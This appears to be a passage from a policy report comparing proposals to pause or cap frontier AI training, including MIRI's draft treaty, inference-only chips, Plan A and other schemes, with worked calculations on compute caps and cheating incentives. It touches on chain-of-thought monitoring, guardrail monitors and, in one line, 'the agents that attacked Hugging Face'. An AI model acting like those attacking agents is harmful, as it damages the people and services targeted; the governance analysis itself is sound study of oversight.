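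OpenAI and Anthropic mostly used the slowdowns to protect the kind of model they already build, by securing their systems and model weights, improving alignment and detecting misuse. Neither company said it was slowing down to develop a modular architecture, a predictor without goals or a system with a proof of safety.

The pauses were too short for most such work, but Pachocki's September essay suggests another reason. He writes that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally. Training on human ratings was important for the first AI assistants, for example, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. He also doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models behave in new situations. Someone who holds these views will prefer to improve the current design step by step.

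Yet the delay to pretraining was a good opportunity to try at least one alternative, selective gradient masking, which developers have to build in during pretraining to get its full benefit. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay sets a company back as much as a design that needs 20% more compute. In Shilov and colleagues' small models, the general knowledge lost to masking was equivalent to about a third of that extra compute. If the result held for large models, a company that can wait six weeks could accept that loss. The loss in medicine and chemistry would be much larger.

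Pachocki's proposed limit could give companies a stronger reason to consider other designs. If they are not allowed to pass a threshold until they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, one option is to build models that are easier to monitor. Watts and Sokol hope to do this by putting dangerous knowledge into separate modules. Because the 14-day rule exempts safety research, Anthropic could also use its newest model to design and test such architectures while it waits.

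## Enforced limits on training and what they would make room for

Anthropic's delay bound only Anthropic. To bind everyone, governments would have to agree on a limit, detect anyone who broke it and be able to stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its 15 articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

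The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of an Executive Council, whose decisions would need the consent of every member. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the details.

### What the MIRI draft would limit

The central rule limits training compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it.

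| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers may go ahead without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may do it without a special exception |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Nobody may do it |

The main limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much compute as it allows. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by the middle of that year, though people could keep using them. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only training techniques on an approved list.

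Enforcing the limit would depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and put it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would get almost none.

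Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s because that many chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could train a small model but would find it impractical to break the main limit. Data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. Finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

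Inspectors at each facility would use cameras, power readings and repeats of declared jobs to check what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model), so slow cables could restrict a site to inference. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they did not think running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That view is harder to defend now that, by Amodei's account, AI systems help build their successors. Inspectors may have to judge what a model is working on, which is much harder than recognising a training run.

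The draft would also ban or closely monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways to train models across scattered chips, and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this restriction is workable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

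### How safer designs would fare under the draft

Drexler's bounded services fit the draft well, because the draft encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. Companies could also put CaMeL around existing models, since it requires no new training.

Selective gradient masking would need approval, but researchers could test it on a much larger scale than they have so far. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word piece. A model with 25 billion weights, about 100 times as many as Shilov and colleagues used, would need

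6 × 25 billion × 500 billion = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

to learn from 500 billion word pieces. That is in the middle band.

The limits would cause more problems for Scientist AI. A guardrail as smart as the agents it monitors could need far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and officials could classify its training method as a banned improvement to general-purpose AI. The technical body could make an exception, but either government could veto it. The draft would give LawZero more time but might forbid the experiment it most needs.

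A compute limit also applies equally to safe and unsafe designs. If a safer design needs 6% more compute to perform as well as an ordinary one, a company can normally make up the difference by training longer. At the limit it can't, so the safer design stays permanently behind. To avoid discouraging safer designs, officials would have to allow them more compute.

### Enforcement and exit

Each country could face up to 20 surprise inspections a year and would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council would first have to agree to an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers. Other countries would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

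If sanctions failed, a country could take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sabotaging computers to military strikes on a data centre. That threat might deter a small country. But if the United States or China took such actions against the other, it would risk war between nuclear powers, and the agreement depends most on those two countries.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits, including years of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest that a single, internationally monitored project could then proceed cautiously. A country that wanted to leave earlier would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters.

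### Why a fixed cap weakens

A limit on compute is only an indirect limit on capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a fixed cap *C* permits, after *t* years, as much capability as

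*C* × *g*ᵗ

would have bought at the start. This quantity is called effective compute. The second column of the table uses an invented sixfold rate to represent a world in which AI systems speed up the research.

| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute at threefold gains | At sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the original cap | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
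| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

The unmonitored runs also become a problem. With threefold annual gains, a run of 10²² FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁴ runs after about 4.2 years, and with sixfold gains after 2.6 years. Developers could then do without approval what the agreement originally forbade. The 16 unregistered H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden level today, but 27 days after three years of threefold gains.

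Officials could lower the limits to compensate. To offset three years of threefold annual gains, they would have to cut the main limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and the largest unregistered cluster from 16 H100s to less than one. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason. Making a cap ten times stricter adds 2.1 years of delay if efficiency triples annually, but 12.6 years if it improves by only 20% a year. A cap might itself slow these gains somewhat, because researchers could no longer test ideas in very large training runs. But progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two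 years of gains at the threefold rate.

Governments could also define the limit by time. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea from the nuclear deal with Iran, whose negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Governments would set the rules so that a skilled team would always need a certain amount of time to build the forbidden system. They would still have to estimate how good secret algorithms were, but the rule would make clear when to tighten the limits.

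### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building limits on training into chips, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which leave out or restrict operations that training requires. Some could have one approved model's weights built into the circuits.

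*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (published in English by Mint), summarises the argument of the report they helped write. They call the plan a "hardwired pause" and believe it could last a decade or more. People would keep the economic benefits of existing models while countries gradually retired the older chips.

The plan is plausible mainly because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and shipping one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. A single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A government that wanted to evade the pause could not easily build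 a second supply chain in secret.

An owner could try to hide old chips. Eichengreen and colleagues say that going significantly beyond a model like Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to pretend throughout that they were only running inference. But better algorithms also weaken this protection, because a forbidden run that needs, say, 300,000 of today's chips would then need fewer.

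| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 39,500 | 5,200 |
| 2 times | 9,400 | 290 |
| 3 times | 1,200 | 5 |

If algorithms keep becoming more efficient at the historical rate, the pause could not last a decade, because the forbidden training would by then need only five chips, which anyone can hide. If efficiency instead grew 1.5 times a year, the pause might last that long, provided governments had carefully counted the existing chips at the start. Eichengreen and colleagues say that the duration depends on efficiency gains, but it depends on them so strongly that "a decade or more" is in effect a forecast about algorithms. Combining the plan with some restriction on research would be safer.

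The hardwired pause would end with a much smaller overhang than a cap on training runs, which is a clear advantage. Factories stop making the chips, so no large stock builds up. After the pause, factories would need time to resume production, and capabilities would probably rise gradually.

But the pause would do nothing about the models people already have. A chip that runs only approved models would still run the agents that attacked Hugging Face if officials had approved them. If a model's weights were built into a circuit, nobody could correct a dangerous flaw discovered after approval. The companies that own the approved models would also face no new competitors for years. Eichengreen and colleagues recognise this last problem and say regulators would have to stop the companies from exploiting their position.

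Enforced limits on training would leave some room for research in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where people could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Researchers could train a Predictor there at full scale. The preserves would be more useful to designers of safer systems than MIRI's approved list if the sites had enough chips and their operators did not use them to build the next frontier model.

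Governments could start sooner with an ordinary law. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could require companies to use all their computing power on inference for customers, as a stopgap until officials have a better system that lets training resume.

### Plans that say what may be built

Some proposals focus less on enforcement and more on what the limit should allow. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose that one international organisation develop all advanced general AI, while its member states ban everyone else from doing so. Companies could still build narrow systems.

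In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Protein-folding software is highly intelligent in his sense but neither general nor autonomous. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP. That cap is 1,000 times MIRI's limit. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at MIRI's limit would take 6.3 years to reach the effective compute that Aguirre's cap would allow today.

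Wasil and colleagues' *Affirmative safety* proposes no fixed cap and would let developers of high-risk AI proceed once a regulator accepted their safety case.

Plan A, the most recent of these proposals, comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that Lifland and five co-authors published in July 2026. They describe how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies would do their research in the open, and an international Consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. Even with the delay, the world's output might double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

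The shortest is the Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a ban that the Future of Life Institute announced in October 2025. Its early supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

| Plan | Designs allowed | Who decides | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Narrow AI anywhere, advanced general AI only in the consortium | The member states | The consortium's own safety work |
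| *Affirmative safety* | Any design with a strong enough safety case | A regulator | Evidence about the system, and about the company's security and emergency plans |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Mainly tools that lack autonomy, generality or high intelligence | National authorities, and an international agreement for the cap | Safety cases that put a bound on the risk |
| Plan A | Systems that use algorithms the Consortium permits | The United States and China, through the Consortium | Confidence on both sides that the systems are safe |
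| Statement on Superintelligence | Anything short of superintelligence | Nobody specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |

*Affirmative safety* and Aguirre's plan give developers the best reason to choose a safer design. If a company accepted the safety tax and could prove a limit on the harm its modular system might do, it could proceed while a rival with an opaque model had to wait. Under MIRI's cap, the modular system would have to stop training at 10²⁴ FLOP like any other system, unless it got an exception.

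This advantage depends on regulators being able to judge the evidence. If they accepted Astra's test results as proof of low risk, developers would have no reason to build anything else. If they demanded full proof of safety, they would in effect ban all general-purpose models. A compute cap is cruder, but inspectors can check compliance without having to judge safety evidence. Governments could use both, with a low cap by default and a higher one for designs that meet a demanding safety-case requirement.

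The Statement leaves open which systems count as superintelligence, how many scientists make a consensus and who would announce it. Its signatories can agree on a prohibition while disagreeing on these points. This vagueness helps explain how the Statement attracted such varied support, but it would make the prohibition hard to enforce.

### One project or many

MAGIC would restrict advanced AI to a single consortium, which is easy to monitor but would hold extraordinary power over everyone else. Plan A instead lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes this as an attempt to avoid both losing control of AI and giving a few executives or officials a monopoly over it.

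Spreading the technology creates a different danger. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power and banned algorithms would accumulate during the 2030s. Because the algorithms would be public, a secret project that broke the ban could start using all of them at once and might reach superintelligence within a week. Each year, more projects would have the means to do this.

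If each project has a 1% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of *N* projects does so within ten years is

1 − 0.99^(10*N*).

That is about 10% for one project, 63% for ten and 87% for 20. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why an agreement that works well among two or three projects could fail among 20. Plan A would deter cheating partly through what thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's computing power. That works only if the other side notices the cheating in time, and a week is very little time. A limit on chip production would reduce this danger more reliably, but would give up some of the economic growth expected under Plan A.

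### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on training, and Nautilus reports that both have refused to slow AI through regulation. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and when Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Trump dismissed the idea as a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. China's government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, mainly to coordinate rules and widen access to AI, but did not offer to cap its own training.

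ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the American objection that slowing down would let China take the lead. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. When American companies slow down, their Chinese rivals have less to copy and slow down as well. This is a good argument that the United States could slow down modestly on its own without losing its lead, but not that it could pause for ten years, since China would eventually catch up by its own efforts.

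Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They expect it to appear if leaders come to believe superintelligence could kill everyone, and they point out that governments reject far smaller risks in other fields, such as nuclear power. Meanwhile, the two countries could take smaller steps, such as setting up hotlines, telling each other where their data centres are and announcing large training runs in advance. These steps would build on a 2024 understanding that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

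In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they too want governments to develop ways of verifying an agreement now, so that the option exists if automated AI research becomes dangerous. This makes sense even for someone who opposes a treaty today, because inspection technology takes years to build. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring devices inside the chips could take another two to five years.

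### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of a treaty limiting AI training often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has 191 parties, and historians generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions.

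That record would be a success for many treaties but a failure for this one, because Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their draft therefore requires countries that leave to give up their chips, while the nuclear treaty has no such requirement for reactors. A government determined to cheat would presumably ignore that clause too. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. These would work without the cheater's cooperation, so they deserve a bigger place in the plan than the commentary gives them.

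Eichengreen and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. Countries deal with each other year after year, so a government that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose cheating is worth 10 units at once, and the collapse of the agreement costs 2 units in every later year. If a government values each year at 90% of the year before, the future losses are worth

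2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18 units,

and it should keep its word. At 80%, they are worth only 8 units, and it should cheat. Eichengreen and colleagues list impatient politicians among the threats to their plan.

The argument also assumes that a country can still retaliate after another cheats. A country that secretly built and controlled superintelligence might not have to fear retaliation. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain if the limit is set well below superintelligence, because a cheater would gain only a modest advantage and others would have time to respond.

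### Who controls the limit, and who can end it

A treaty that lets governments track chips, read training data and follow researchers from job to job gives them powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

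The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is decades away or nobody can build it, the surveillance would bring little benefit. According to thezvi, the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence is not coming soon. How much surveillance is acceptable therefore depends partly on a forecast. Governments could limit the damage from a wrong forecast by making the surveillance powers expire unless legislators renew them.

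Bostrom's worry that a pause could become permanent by accident also applies to a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can prevent the other from relaxing the rules. Officials would expect blame for any disaster after they lifted a limit, but hardly any for cures that nobody discovered because they kept it. The evidence meant to justify ending the ban may also be impossible to collect under it, because alignment researchers can hardly build a record of success with advanced systems that the treaty forbids anyone to train.

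Scher and colleagues argue that leaders could end a long halt early if alignment proved easier than expected, and the draft requires a review conference every three years. Plan A has a target date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

A review conference cannot do much if nobody has produced new evidence since the last one. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit in small steps. At each review, they might permit a few monitored runs with three times the previous compute, but only for designs that had passed a safety case at the level below. Researchers could then test a Predictor or a compartmentalised model at each new scale, and the results would give both governments a reason to raise the limit again or keep it.
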